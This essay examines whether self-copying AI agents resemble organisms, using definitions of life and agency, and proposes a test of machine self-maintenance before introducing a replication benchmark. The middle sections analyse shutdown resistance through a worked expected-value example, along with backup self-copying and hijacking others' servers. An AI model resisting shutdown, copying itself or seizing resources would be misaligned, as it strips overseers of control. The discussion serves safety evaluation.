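# Judging when a machine behaves like a living organism, and whether that makes it dangerous

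## Tools, organisms and what separates them

A machine can have the ability to copy itself without the ability to maintain itself, or the reverse. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, but it can't restore its code if a virus scanner deletes half of it, and it stops running when the computer loses power. A bacterium also copies itself, by dividing, and between divisions it feeds, replaces worn-out molecules and repairs its own damage.

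A tool is a system whose goals, upkeep and reproduction all come from its users or makers. An organism is a system that keeps itself going by its own activity (self-maintenance) and belongs to a line that reproduces. A hammer and a bacterium are easy to classify. A computer worm is harder because it copies itself, but its author supplies its goal and nothing maintains it. Some AI systems are now hard to classify for similar reasons, since they can copy themselves to other computers and a few can keep themselves running for a time. How close such a system is to being an organism is a separate question from how dangerous it is, though people easily confuse the two. Biologists and philosophers have long argued about what makes something alive, and the cases they disagree on are a good guide to the cases that machines now raise.

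### Five families of definitions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of life. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2023) lists 135 definitions, the oldest from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life* offers no hope of a consensus soon. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) sorts the main proposals into five families, roughly in order of age.

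The thermodynamic family goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In matter left to itself, temperatures even out, reactions finish, and entropy, a measure of disorder, reaches its maximum. Schrödinger (1944) argued in *What is Life?* that an organism avoids this state for so long by drawing order from its surroundings, as food or sunlight, and so ridding itself of the entropy it inevitably produces. Entropy equals k log D, where D measures disorder and k is a constant. Reversing the sign gives k log (1/D), a measure of order, which is the "negative entropy" he said an organism feeds on.

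Tibor Gánti's chemoton, first proposed in 1971, is a model of a minimal cell made of three coupled parts: a metabolism, a membrane, and a molecule that stores information and serves as a template. The model is based on five criteria that every living individual must meet, which Bedau's *What is Life?* lists as wholeness, metabolism, inherent stability, an information store in active use, and flexible control. Gánti separately listed reproduction, the capacity to evolve and mortality as "potential" criteria, which life needs to populate a planet but which a given individual may lack.

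The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, in 1972. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) reproduces their definition. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continuously regenerate the network and make the machine a distinct unit in space. A cell fits this definition because its chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry in. A car factory is allopoietic, their theory's term for the opposite case, because it makes cars and never another factory.

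In 1994 Gerald Joyce published the best-known Darwinian definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which NASA uses as a working definition. Such evolution requires reproduction with heritable variation, meaning that copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies. Some of those differences must also affect how many offspring a copy leaves.

The last family of definitions doesn't rely on a single test. In the cluster version, living things share most of a list of hallmarks, none of which is necessary. Bedau cites a list of eight by Farmer and Belin, including metabolism, self-reproduction and stability under disturbance. In the graded version, things can be more or less alive. In *What Lives?* (2025), Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked 68 researchers to define life in about three sentences, then had three language models score how far each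 pair of answers agreed, from −1 to 1. The answers formed a continuum with no sharp divisions. This is evidence about opinions, which could vary continuously even if there were a sharp boundary between living and nonliving things. The researchers were also hand-picked, and 41 of them worked in the United States.

A virus, a mule and a flame are awkward cases that separate the families. A virus is genetic material in a protein coat, and only a living cell can copy it. A mule is the sterile offspring of a horse and a donkey.

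| Family | Virus | Mule | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Not alive outside a cell, where it is inert | Alive | Hard to exclude |
| Chemoton | Not alive: no metabolism of its own | Alive: reproduction is only a potential criterion | Not alive: stores no information |
| Autopoietic | Not alive: the infected cell makes its parts | Alive | Not alive: makes no lasting parts or boundary |
| Darwinian | Disputed: evolves, but depends on a cell | Disputed: sterile, but born of lines that evolve | Not alive: spreads, but passes on no heritable differences |
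| Cluster or graded | Borderline | Alive, though short of a hallmark | Has a few hallmarks |

A flame can pass a weak test of upkeep. It keeps its shape while its molecules constantly change, which Bedau notes is something like a metabolism, and it lasts as long as fuel arrives. A server that stays on as long as someone pays the electricity bill does no more than the flame does. A useful test has to look at what the system rebuilds or secures for itself.

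The Darwinian definition seems to imply that a healthy mule is not alive. Gánti's two lists avoid this problem, and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry concluded from them that living things and things able to evolve form two overlapping sets. Ordinary organisms belong to both sets, mules only to the first, and viruses and self-copying programs only to the second. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, accepts the two sets but thinks that Gánti never justified his lists, because natural selection has no foresight and cannot aim at the survival of life as a whole. He argues instead that evolution happens to populations rather than individuals. Selection presupposes that some members of a population leave no offspring, and a mule carries genes from a pool that does evolve, so it can count as alive. The drawback is that whether an animal is alive then depends partly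 on its relatives. Chodasewicz also concedes that belonging to a population cannot be enough, since an animal's droppings would then qualify. He therefore requires that the individual also sustain itself. His working definition, a self-sustaining object belonging to a set that can evolve, is close to the sense of "organism" given above.

The virus is the most relevant case for machines because the dispute is about how much outside help a living thing may have. *Viruses in astrobiology* gives both sides. Viruses cannot use outside matter and energy to build internal order as cells do, but they carry genomes, reproduce and evolve. A third camp, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, considers a virus alive inside an infected cell and only a seed outside it. Much also depends on what "self-sustaining" means. Benner (2010), in *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk*, reports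 that the NASA panel behind the definition meant that no intelligent being should have to provide a living thing's food, not that life must do without food. On that reading, a virus could count as self-sustaining because nobody tends it in the wild, but a program running on servers that a company powers, repairs and pays for would not.

No known organism makes everything it needs. Hintze points out that humans need a mate to reproduce, and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. So it is more useful to ask what a system makes for itself and what it gets from a host. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose copies can be copied in turn, and its host is whatever supplies the machinery it does not make. A cell is the host of a virus, and a computer is the host of a worm.

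### How a machine can build its equal

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. One reason to doubt this is that a builder seems to need both a plan of its product and the equipment to carry out the plan, so the product ought to be simpler than the builder, and each generation simpler than the one before. Putting a complete plan of the builder inside the builder does not obviously help, because the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

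Von Neumann's way out was to use one description twice. His machine has a constructor, which can build whatever a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates any description without regard to its meaning. Write A for the constructor, B for the copier and D(A+B) for a description of the two together, which leaves the description itself out. Reproduction then takes two steps:

1. The constructor reads D(A+B) as instructions and builds a new A and a new B.
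2. The copier duplicates D(A+B) and attaches the duplicate to the new pair.

The offspring is A + B + D(A+B), identical to the parent, so it can repeat the process. The machine avoids the regress because it only has to copy its description, not describe it.

This arrangement also permits evolution. Suppose the description includes extra equipment, E, that plays no part in reproduction. If the passage about E is miscopied, the offspring inherits the error and later builds children with an altered E, giving them the altered description too. The lineage can change, and in principle grow more complex, while the machinery of reproduction stays intact. Living cells work in a comparable way, using DNA both as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy. Von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

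Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine on an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states and changing by fixed rules according to its neighbours. Arthur Burks completed the manuscript and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, on a slightly different grid with 32 states. The machine's body took up 6,329 squares and its description 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion time steps to reproduce once. Such machines are fragile, and nearly any disturbance makes them fall apart, so the design proves that evolving machines are possible but is not a good example of one. They also have a host of a kind, since the rules of the grid do for them what physics does for a cell.

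### Models, weights and harnesses

Most of these AI systems are language models running inside other software. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. A developer trains it to predict text by adjusting the numbers until the predictions are good. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment; a program picks one, appends it and runs the formula again. The finished numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned and fit in a file. Like a virus particle outside a cell, the file is inert until a computer with enough memory loads it and runs the calculations.

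A model produces only text, so it needs a harness to copy files or rent servers. The harness is software that carries out the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it, gives it tools such as a web browser, and keeps notes from one step to the next. A model in a harness is called an agent. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. An agent built on an open-weight model may not need to smuggle out its weights, because it can download a fresh copy.

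An agent could reproduce by copying itself or by building a new network. A language model ordinarily cannot read its own weights, but Hintze notes that an agent with access to the file system where they are stored could copy the file and start a new instance of itself. Copying takes few resources and is exact. Building an offspring takes much more, because the parent has to write the code that defines and trains the new network and provide the training text, and someone or something has to pay for the training run. Errors arise during this process and the offspring can inherit them, as Hintze found with very small models.

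In von Neumann's scheme, copying a model's weights uses the copier but not the constructor. Nothing reads the file as instructions for building a computer or a harness, so both must already exist at the destination, or the agent must bring the harness and find a computer to run it on. In this respect a copied model is closer to a virus than to a bacterium. Exact copies also contain no variation, so natural selection cannot act on a line that reproduces only by copying its weights. Such a line could still spread widely, which is one reason to treat evolution and danger as separate questions.

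The autopoietic definition is harder to apply. Hintze thinks language models come close to meeting it, because they already write code and training data used to make and run language models. Connor and Defant class neural networks as allopoietic, because an outside objective shapes them and their output is something other than themselves. Much of this disagreement is about where the system ends. A single model answering questions produces text. A company that uses its model to help build the next one contains a loop of self-production, but the model needs the company's staff, money and machines to complete it.

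Judging a system begins with choosing a criterion, because being alive, being an agent and being dangerous call for different evidence. The next step is to examine what the system does. Does it keep itself going? Does it make copies that can copy themselves again? If it is a physical machine, how much of its own body can it build? Do the copies vary, pass on their differences and compete? Does its continuation serve its own goal or that of someone who set it running? The last steps are to estimate whether a population of copies would grow faster than people removed it, and to decide which results should trigger which responses.

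## Choosing the criterion: alive, an agent, or dangerous?

Whether something is alive, whether it is an agent and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. The bacteria that turn milk into yoghurt are alive and act on their own behalf, but they do people no harm. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, although biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. A landmine is neither alive nor an agent, but it can kill someone decades after soldiers laid it.

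Judging whether a machine is alive requires choosing a definition of life and checking the machine against it. Whether it is an agent depends on where its activity and goals come from. How dangerous it is depends on how much harm it can do, how far it can spread and how hard it is to stop.

### How far experts disagree about life

The survey of 68 researchers described earlier gives some idea of how much calling something "alive" depends on who is judging. Bender and colleagues posted it in 2025, and the journal *Biological Theory* published it in 2026. In the 2025 version, the three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) compared every pair of definitions. Each model scored each pair six times, three times in each order, so each pair's final score is an average of 18. A clustering program then merged the most similar definitions step by step, stopping before it joined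 clearly different ideas.

This left eight groups. Two neighbouring groups hold 45 of the 68 definitions. One describes life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information, and the other as a process that organises itself by using up energy. The average score was 0.51 within groups and 0.15 between them. On the models' scale from −1 to 1, 0.15 means slight overlap, so most of the researchers were stressing different things rather than contradicting each other, though scores between groups varied widely and some pairs did conflict. The models may also have overstated the agreement, since all three rated definitions as similar more readily than as opposed. The exact groups deserve little weight, because the three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54 per cent of pairs, and one model alone produced seven groups while another produced eleven.

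Bender and colleagues also sorted the definitions by hand, independently of the models. They listed 17 researchers whose definitions involve autonomy, agency or goals, 14 whose definitions mention replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity, and eight whose definitions require particular materials or components. Seven argued against any firm definition. Just over half of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree, and 43 per cent make it depend partly on the observer.

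Suppose a law required some response when software "comes alive", and an AI agent then copied its weights to a rented server. Christoph Adami defines life as "information that can replicate itself", so the agent would be alive, as would any computer worm. Pizzi's definition requires carbon-based elements, so the agent would not be alive. Chris Fields defines being alive as being considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive, so the answer would depend on what people thought of the agent. The three could agree on every fact about the server and still disagree about whether the agent was alive, so investigating the server further would not settle the question.

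The biochemist Nick Lane, also among the 68, objected that any line drawn across a continuum is arbitrary. But an arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it refers to something measurable, as a speed limit does. A threshold for self-copying machines could specify, for example, how many days a system has run without human help or how many working copies it has made, and the rule would then not need the word "alive".

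### Three conditions for agency

"Agent" has a loose sense and a strict one. Software engineers use the loose sense, in which a language model in a harness is an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known AI textbook has an even looser definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. That would include a thermostat. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed such definitions and summarized what they shared as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within an environment. They drew three conditions from this summary, all of which a system must meet to count as an agent.

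The first is individuality, meaning the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need one too, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it makes its own membrane and keeps replacing its parts.

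Next, the system must be the source of its activity, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. This condition is hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird travels on the energy of the wind. Measuring whether changes inside the system predict changes outside it is not enough either. A person diving off a cliff and a person slipping off it fall in almost the same way, mainly because of gravity, but only the dive is an action.

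Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions on their interaction, such as the ground under the diver's feet. Then

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These equations say that each side changes in a way that depends on both, so they treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a further equation,

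Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q,

where p is some of those conditions and T is a stretch of time. During T, the system's own state changes p. The diver's muscles push off from the rock, which removes the support of the ground, and gravity does the rest.

The remaining condition, normativity, is that the system must act according to its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself and not just for an observer. A bacterium can fail to find sugar and starve, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body but serve none of the patient's norms, so they are not actions. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the warming is not the kitten's action because the mother does it.

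Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on another, supports another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help sustain the network. Living things fit this description, but it doesn't mention chemistry. Networks of habits or brain activity could fit it too, so a machine is not excluded in principle.

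| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium | AI agent on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: a factory makes it and a household looks after it | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | No: the company stores, powers and repairs it |
| Source of its activity | Weakly: it switches the heating on and off, by a fixed rule | Yes: it changes how its flagella turn, and so where it swims | Partly: a user sets it going, and it then chooses its own steps |
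| Norms of its own | No: the household chooses the temperature, and a cold house does not harm the thermostat | Yes: sugar keeps it going and poison breaks it down | No: its training and its user supply its goals |

The verdicts on the AI agent follow *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which applied the conditions to ChatGPT and to the add-ons that turn language models into agents. Nothing the model does produces or maintains the model. It is hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text passing through the network, the network itself and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. The norms also come from outside. Developers choose the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong the model's output is during training, and a deployed model does not risk falling apart when it makes a mistake.

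Barandiaran and Almendros give a more mixed verdict on the source of activity. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can steer itself. A harness adds to this with notes, plans, tools and rounds of self-checking. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control of his life by leaving himself instructions. In their terms, the model's output is "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but the model has no purpose of its own.

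Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote when agents did much worse than people on long tasks, and they thought a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to. Newer models often catch and correct errors partway through a task. This makes a model more the source of its own actions, but the other two verdicts don't change, because they depend on who maintains the system and who sets its goals.

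The verdict is less certain for a software agent that runs on a rented server, has to earn the rent, and loses the server if it misses a payment. It needs income to keep running and must keep running to earn income, which is a small loop of the kind that the 2009 definition describes. A missed payment would be bad for the loop itself, whatever the agent's makers wanted. The agent would still make none of its own hardware, and a spare copy of its weights could sit on a disk indefinitely, so its existence would be less precarious than a bacterium's. The definition sets no minimum size for the loop, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this system counts as an agent.

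In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) want to replace the single verdict with a profile of four properties: autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. A system is autonomous if it can regenerate the structures that channel its own processes, as a cell regenerates its enzymes and membrane. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It has agency, in their sense, if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with the environment accordingly. It is open-ended if it can remake its own future possibilities, including the norms by which it would succeed or fail. They do not treat these properties as stages that every system goes through in the same order.

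They criticise the 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues for relying on self-stabilisation, which a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat also show. The objection seems partly unfair, since that account already requires the norms to come from the system itself, and a thermostat fails that test. The profile is more useful for showing how uneven an AI agent's abilities are. The agent can plan many steps ahead and foresee that a disk will fill up, but it regenerates almost none of the structures that keep it running, whereas a bacterium rebuilds nearly all of itself and looks ahead very little. Simply classifying the machine as "not an agent" hides how well it can plan, which is the ability that matters most in one of the main arguments about danger.

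### Whether danger requires a motive

Many warnings about AI start from the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. A machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that this looks for the danger in the wrong place. His argument runs as follows:

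1. Intelligence is an ability to learn and act in many environments. It does not give a machine a reason to do anything, so more intelligence would not by itself turn a tool against its users.
2. What would do so is agency, by which he means the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. People have only ever observed this in living things.
3. Living things have it because an organism that stops capturing energy and rebuilding itself dies. Survival is its first business, whether or not it can think.
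4. Evolution produced this kind of agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced human intelligence.
5. A machine that gathered its own energy and built its own replacements could therefore spread like an invasive species with hardly any intelligence, and engineers might create one, deliberately or by accident, well before anyone creates a superintelligence.

Hossaini supports this with examples of simple systems doing surprisingly complex things. Bees solve counting tasks by the way they fly past a target, and an artificial network of four neurons can do something similar. A crude robot described in 1998 used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. These examples show that complex behaviour can require little intelligence. But neither the robot nor the four-neuron network fed itself or built a replacement, so they are not evidence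 that such a machine is close to being built.

Hossaini's argument also fails to separate gathering energy from being dangerous, though a thing can do one without the other. A solar-powered garden lamp gathers its own energy and is harmless. Smallpox is one of his own examples of a harmful spreader, yet he says that viruses are inert outside cells and that only bacteria count as alive. The virus spread without a metabolism of its own because its hosts' cells supplied one. A self-copying program could likewise use the electricity that a data centre already supplies. Smallpox was catastrophic because it multiplied faster than people could stop it, which requires neither energy-seeking nor a motive. His conclusion that unintelligent things can be very dangerous is right, but his argument gives agency more importance than that conclusion requires.

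The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reply in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that the machine Hossaini fears is unlikely to exist. They argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas software can move from one computer to another. They also argue that a supposed AI agent could not maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware, and that every organism comes from an earlier one. In their view, any agency a machine appears to have would belong to its makers, who would also be responsible for any harm. The argument about hardware is strong for present systems, but the argument about ancestry is a weaker reason to rule machines out, because the first cells on Earth did not come from earlier cells either.

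Inman Harvey reaches a similar conclusion from the history of engineering. In *Artificial Life*, Harvey (2024) divides AI techniques into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one, which was inspired by living things and made deep learning possible. Yet developers have overwhelmingly framed AI problems computationally, as building tools for people to use. These tools have no agency or motivations of their own, and Harvey writes that the robots "could not care less". If AI harms humanity, the blame may therefore lie entirely with human users.

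Harvey may be right about blame, but a machine can be dangerous without caring about anything, as a landmine is. People can be fully responsible for a machine they can no longer control. To conclude that machines pose no danger of acting against their users, Harvey would also have to show that a machine without motives of its own will not resist being corrected or switched off.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with a harmless goal might still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so unless its designers take precautions, it has a reason to resist being switched off, to copy itself to other machines and to acquire resources. Bostrom named the general claim "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent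 Will* (2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

An agent does not need a metabolism to resist being shut down. Suppose that an agent's only goal, given to it by its user, is to get an archive translated. The chance of success is 0.9 if the agent keeps running and 0.1 if its operator switches it off, since someone else might do the job. Suppose also that an attempt to evade the shutdown would work half the time, and that a failed attempt would leave the chance of success at 0.1. Trying to evade the shutdown then gives a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, against 0.1 for complying. An agent that picks the action most likely to get the archive translated will therefore try to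 evade the shutdown, even though it has no fear of death.

However, the result depends on the numbers. If the operator is about to start a replacement with the same 0.9 chance of finishing, the agent gains nothing by surviving. It was protecting the progress of the translation, not itself as a bacterium does, and a copy could continue that work equally well. For the same reason, such an agent might make backup copies of itself. Good supervision also changes the calculation. If an attempt to survive works only one time in ten, and the operator cancels the whole project after a failed attempt, trying gives a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of finishing, which is slightly worse than complying.

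Bostrom agrees with Hossaini that intelligence does not supply a goal. He has argued elsewhere that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They disagree about whether a goal supplied by someone else is enough to make a machine act independently. Hossaini must assume it is not, and so must anyone who uses Harvey's claim as reassurance. For a capable planner, that assumption looks false, because the agent in the example has no goal except the one it was assigned.

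Omohundro and Bostrom must defend a different premise, that real systems are planners of this kind. Such a system would have to choose its actions by their expected effect on a fairly stable goal, recognise a shutdown as an obstacle, and have no stronger tendency to accept being shut down. Training gives a language model many tendencies, which may include accepting correction and can vary from one prompt to the next, but nobody writes a final goal into it. However, an agent working on a long task does plan towards completing it, and its harness keeps the goal in its context from step to step. We need experiments, rather than philosophical argument, to find out whether such agents resist being switched off.

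Soto and Sonnenschein's point about hardware still applies. A planner that needs people to generate its electricity and replace its broken parts has a reason to keep them cooperative, or at least not to drive them away. This dependence limits what it could gain by resisting, but doesn't remove its reason to do so.

So far, the order in which the two kinds of machine have developed counts against Hossaini's claim about which threat is nearer. Hossaini (2025) recalls in *Special Issue, “What AI Can Learn from Biology”* that his argument began with a 2016 inquiry at RUSI, a London think tank, and first appeared in print in 2019. Neither kind of machine existed then. Since then, agents that plan and carry out long tasks on computers have become common, but nobody has built a machine that makes its own replacements from raw materials.

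### Which question to ask

The right question depends on the decision someone has to make. "Is it alive?" is useful to biologists who study the origin of life or look for life on other planets, if they say which definition they are using. It is a poor question for a regulator or a company's safety team, because experts who agree on all the facts may still answer it differently.

Asking whether a system is an agent is more useful when an investigator wants to know why something went wrong. If the system's goals came from its user, the investigator should look at the instructions. If they came from training, the developer has to look for the same behaviour in every copy of the model. If the system has begun to act to keep itself running, changing its instructions may not be enough. The strict sense of "agent" is much less useful as a test of safety. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that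 language models are autonomous agents, also warn that dismissing these models as mere statistical machines leads people to overlook what they can do.

Anyone deciding whether to release a system, isolate it or shut it down should ask directly whether it is dangerous. The biological properties are still relevant because each can make a harmful system harder to deal with. A system that maintains itself may keep running after its owner stops paying for it. If it copies itself, removing one copy is not enough. If the copies vary and pass on their differences, a defence that works against today's copies may fail against later ones. A system that plans well may also anticipate attempts to stop it.

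None of these properties measures the harm a single copy can do, so they cannot show that a system is safe. A model that helps someone attack a power grid may never copy itself and may stop running as soon as its user closes the window.

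## Testing self-maintenance: does the system keep itself going?

A server can run for years because people maintain it, so a long running time is not evidence of self-maintenance. An investigator has to find out what the system needs, who or what supplies it, and what happens when the supply stops.

### How a cell maintains itself

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil have tried to define self-maintenance exactly. Their central idea is closure of constraints, which Montévil and Mossio set out in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). It starts from a distinction between processes and constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint steers a process and stays the same while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

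Over a longer time, the enzyme wears out and the cell has to make another. The same thing can therefore be a constraint on a short timescale and the product of a process on a longer one. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026) gives the example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which controls what enters and leaves the cell while the cell's chemistry continually repairs the membrane.

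If constraint X steers a process that makes constraint Y, then Y depends on X. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on another in the set and also helps to produce another. *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"* (2020) illustrates this with three constraints, A, B and C:

- A steers the process that makes B.
- B steers the process that makes C.
- C steers the process that makes A.

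In a cell, the membrane stops the ingredients of proteins from drifting away. Structures called ribosomes join these ingredients into enzymes, and some of the enzymes make the fatty molecules that go into the membrane. A cell can be fully closed in the sense that its parts maintain one another, even though it needs matter and energy from outside. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) stresses that feedback alone is not enough for this kind of closure. A thermostat and a heater affect each other, but neither makes or repairs the other.

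A cell is also precarious, meaning it would fall apart without its own activity. A living bacterium in warm broth keeps its membrane intact by replacing damaged parts. A dead one in the same broth has as much food around it but can't replace those parts, so it leaks and breaks up.

The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that many simple systems nobody would call alive also show closure of constraints. If he is right, closure cannot define life, but it can still measure how much of its own upkeep a system does, which is enough for a test of self-maintenance.

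Some organisms can also restore themselves under conditions they were not prepared for. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes flatworms in water containing barium, which blocks channels that their cells rely on. The worms' heads quickly disintegrate. The worms then change the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes, which lets them grow new heads that work despite the barium. The barium would have destroyed a head like the old one again.

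### The withdrawal test

An investigator can test a machine for closure and precariousness in six steps.

1. Draw a boundary around the system and write down what is inside it.
2. List what the system needs to go on running: power, hardware, money, access and repair. Access means accounts, passwords and network connections. An AI agent also needs its notes, and either a model's weights or a paid connection to a model.
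3. Mark who supplies each item. The system may make it, obtain it by its own activity, or receive it from someone else.
4. Withdraw one item, leave the others in place, and wait for longer than the system's reserves would last.
5. Record whether the system restored the item or found a substitute, and who helped. Put the item back before withdrawing the next.
6. With every supply in place, stop the system's own activity and see whether it decays.

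Withdrawing supplies measures closure, the share of a system's needs that it produces or secures itself. Stopping the activity tests for precariousness. A bacterium that runs out of sugar may swim elsewhere or switch to another food, and it can patch small holes in its membrane, but it starves if there is no food within reach. No organism could restore everything it needs, so the result should be a profile of what the system can and cannot restore. A single score would hide that one missing item can stop the whole system.

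An item that the system obtains counts as evidence of self-maintenance even if someone else made it, since animals eat food they did not make. An agent that rents a server with money it earned has obtained the server, whereas an agent that rents one with donated money has received it.

The waiting time in step 4 matters because reserves can look like self-maintenance. An agent with a year's rent in its account will survive a six-month loss of income without doing anything. Built-in responses can mislead too. A hospital's emergency generator restores power within seconds, but only because engineers foresaw a power cut and installed it. The test should therefore include some failures that the makers did not plan for, comparable to the flatworms' exposure to barium. It should also run in an isolated environment with simulated services, because an agent that has lost its server might try to take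 over someone else's. That would still count as self-maintenance, but it would be much more worrying than paying rent.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that a system would need to survive without people. Seven concern hardware, including diagnosing faults, providing spare parts, and protecting machines from weather and animals. Others cover energy supply, sensing, learning and communication. Yamakawa compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT, and language models also supplied the difficulty ratings behind his estimate that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century. The list is a useful checklist, but the estimate deserves little weight.

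### How the boundary changes the verdict

For example, an agent might answer customers' questions for a company, on a computer the company owns. The table shows who would supply the agent's needs under three different boundaries.

| Need | Program alone | Program with its computer | Program with its company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Receives it | Receives it | Buys it from its earnings |
| Hardware | Receives it | Includes it, but cannot replace a broken part | Buys and installs new parts |
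| Money | Does work that brings it in, but the company holds it | The same | Earns it from customers |
| Access | Receives its accounts from staff | The same | Staff open and renew the accounts |
| Repair | May be able to fix its own code | May also move data off a failing disk | Engineers fix the code and the machines |

The program alone restores almost nothing. Including the computer hardly helps, because it adds parts that can break but no way to make or fit replacements. The company restores nearly everything, though it still buys its chips from a supply chain it does not control.

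To avoid crediting the program with what the company does, an investigator can remove things from inside the boundary and see what happens. If the staff leave, the machines eventually fail and nobody replaces them. If the program disappears, the staff reinstall it or buy a competitor's. So the company does far more to maintain the program than the reverse. This could change if companies let their agents do more of the work of running the business, and an investigator could detect the change by repeating the test.

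Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that closure might exist in groups of organisms, such as a symbiosis or an ecosystem, but consider it highly unlikely outside biology. A company with a program inside it is partly a group of organisms, so any closure it has may come entirely from its human members.

The right boundary depends on the reason for the test. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent would keep running after its owner lost interest should draw the boundary around the program. It makes more sense to include the company when the question is whether the agent is likely to be running next year, because a profitable program with a willing host doesn't need to maintain itself.

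### Why backups make software a hard case

Stopping a program does not normally destroy it. If an operator pauses an agent for a year, its files will probably be unchanged and it can resume where it left off, so it would show no sign of decay in step 6. Some bacteria come close to this by forming spores that can lie dormant for years. But a bacterium builds its own spore, whereas an agent's files last because someone keeps the disk safe.

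Backups also make it harder to tell what restored an agent. Suppose an investigator deletes an agent's program files and finds the agent running again a minute later. An operator may have restored the files from a backup. A supervisor, a small program that restarts anything that crashes, may have restored them automatically. Or the agent may have stored a copy elsewhere and arranged for it to start. Only in the last case did the agent maintain itself. If the supervisor lies inside the boundary, the investigator should delete it as well and see whether anything brings it back.

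The investigator also has to decide before the test what will count as the same system continuing. The weights of a popular open-weight model are stored on thousands of computers, so losing one server does not threaten them. But an agent built on that model can lose its notes, accounts, money and progress on its tasks. For an agent, a reasonable criterion is that a running process goes on using the same notes and accounts. Under this criterion, a file that is only stored on a disk is not maintaining itself.

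Easy restarts make software less like an organism, but they also make it harder to get rid of. A program that fails every part of the withdrawal test may still come back if somebody has a copy and wants to run it.

### What models can do when told to

Nobody appears to have put an AI agent through the whole withdrawal test. The closest thing to a standard measurement is RepliBench, a set of tests from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that evaluates AI systems. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the ability to spread without human help into four domains: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five leading models of the time.

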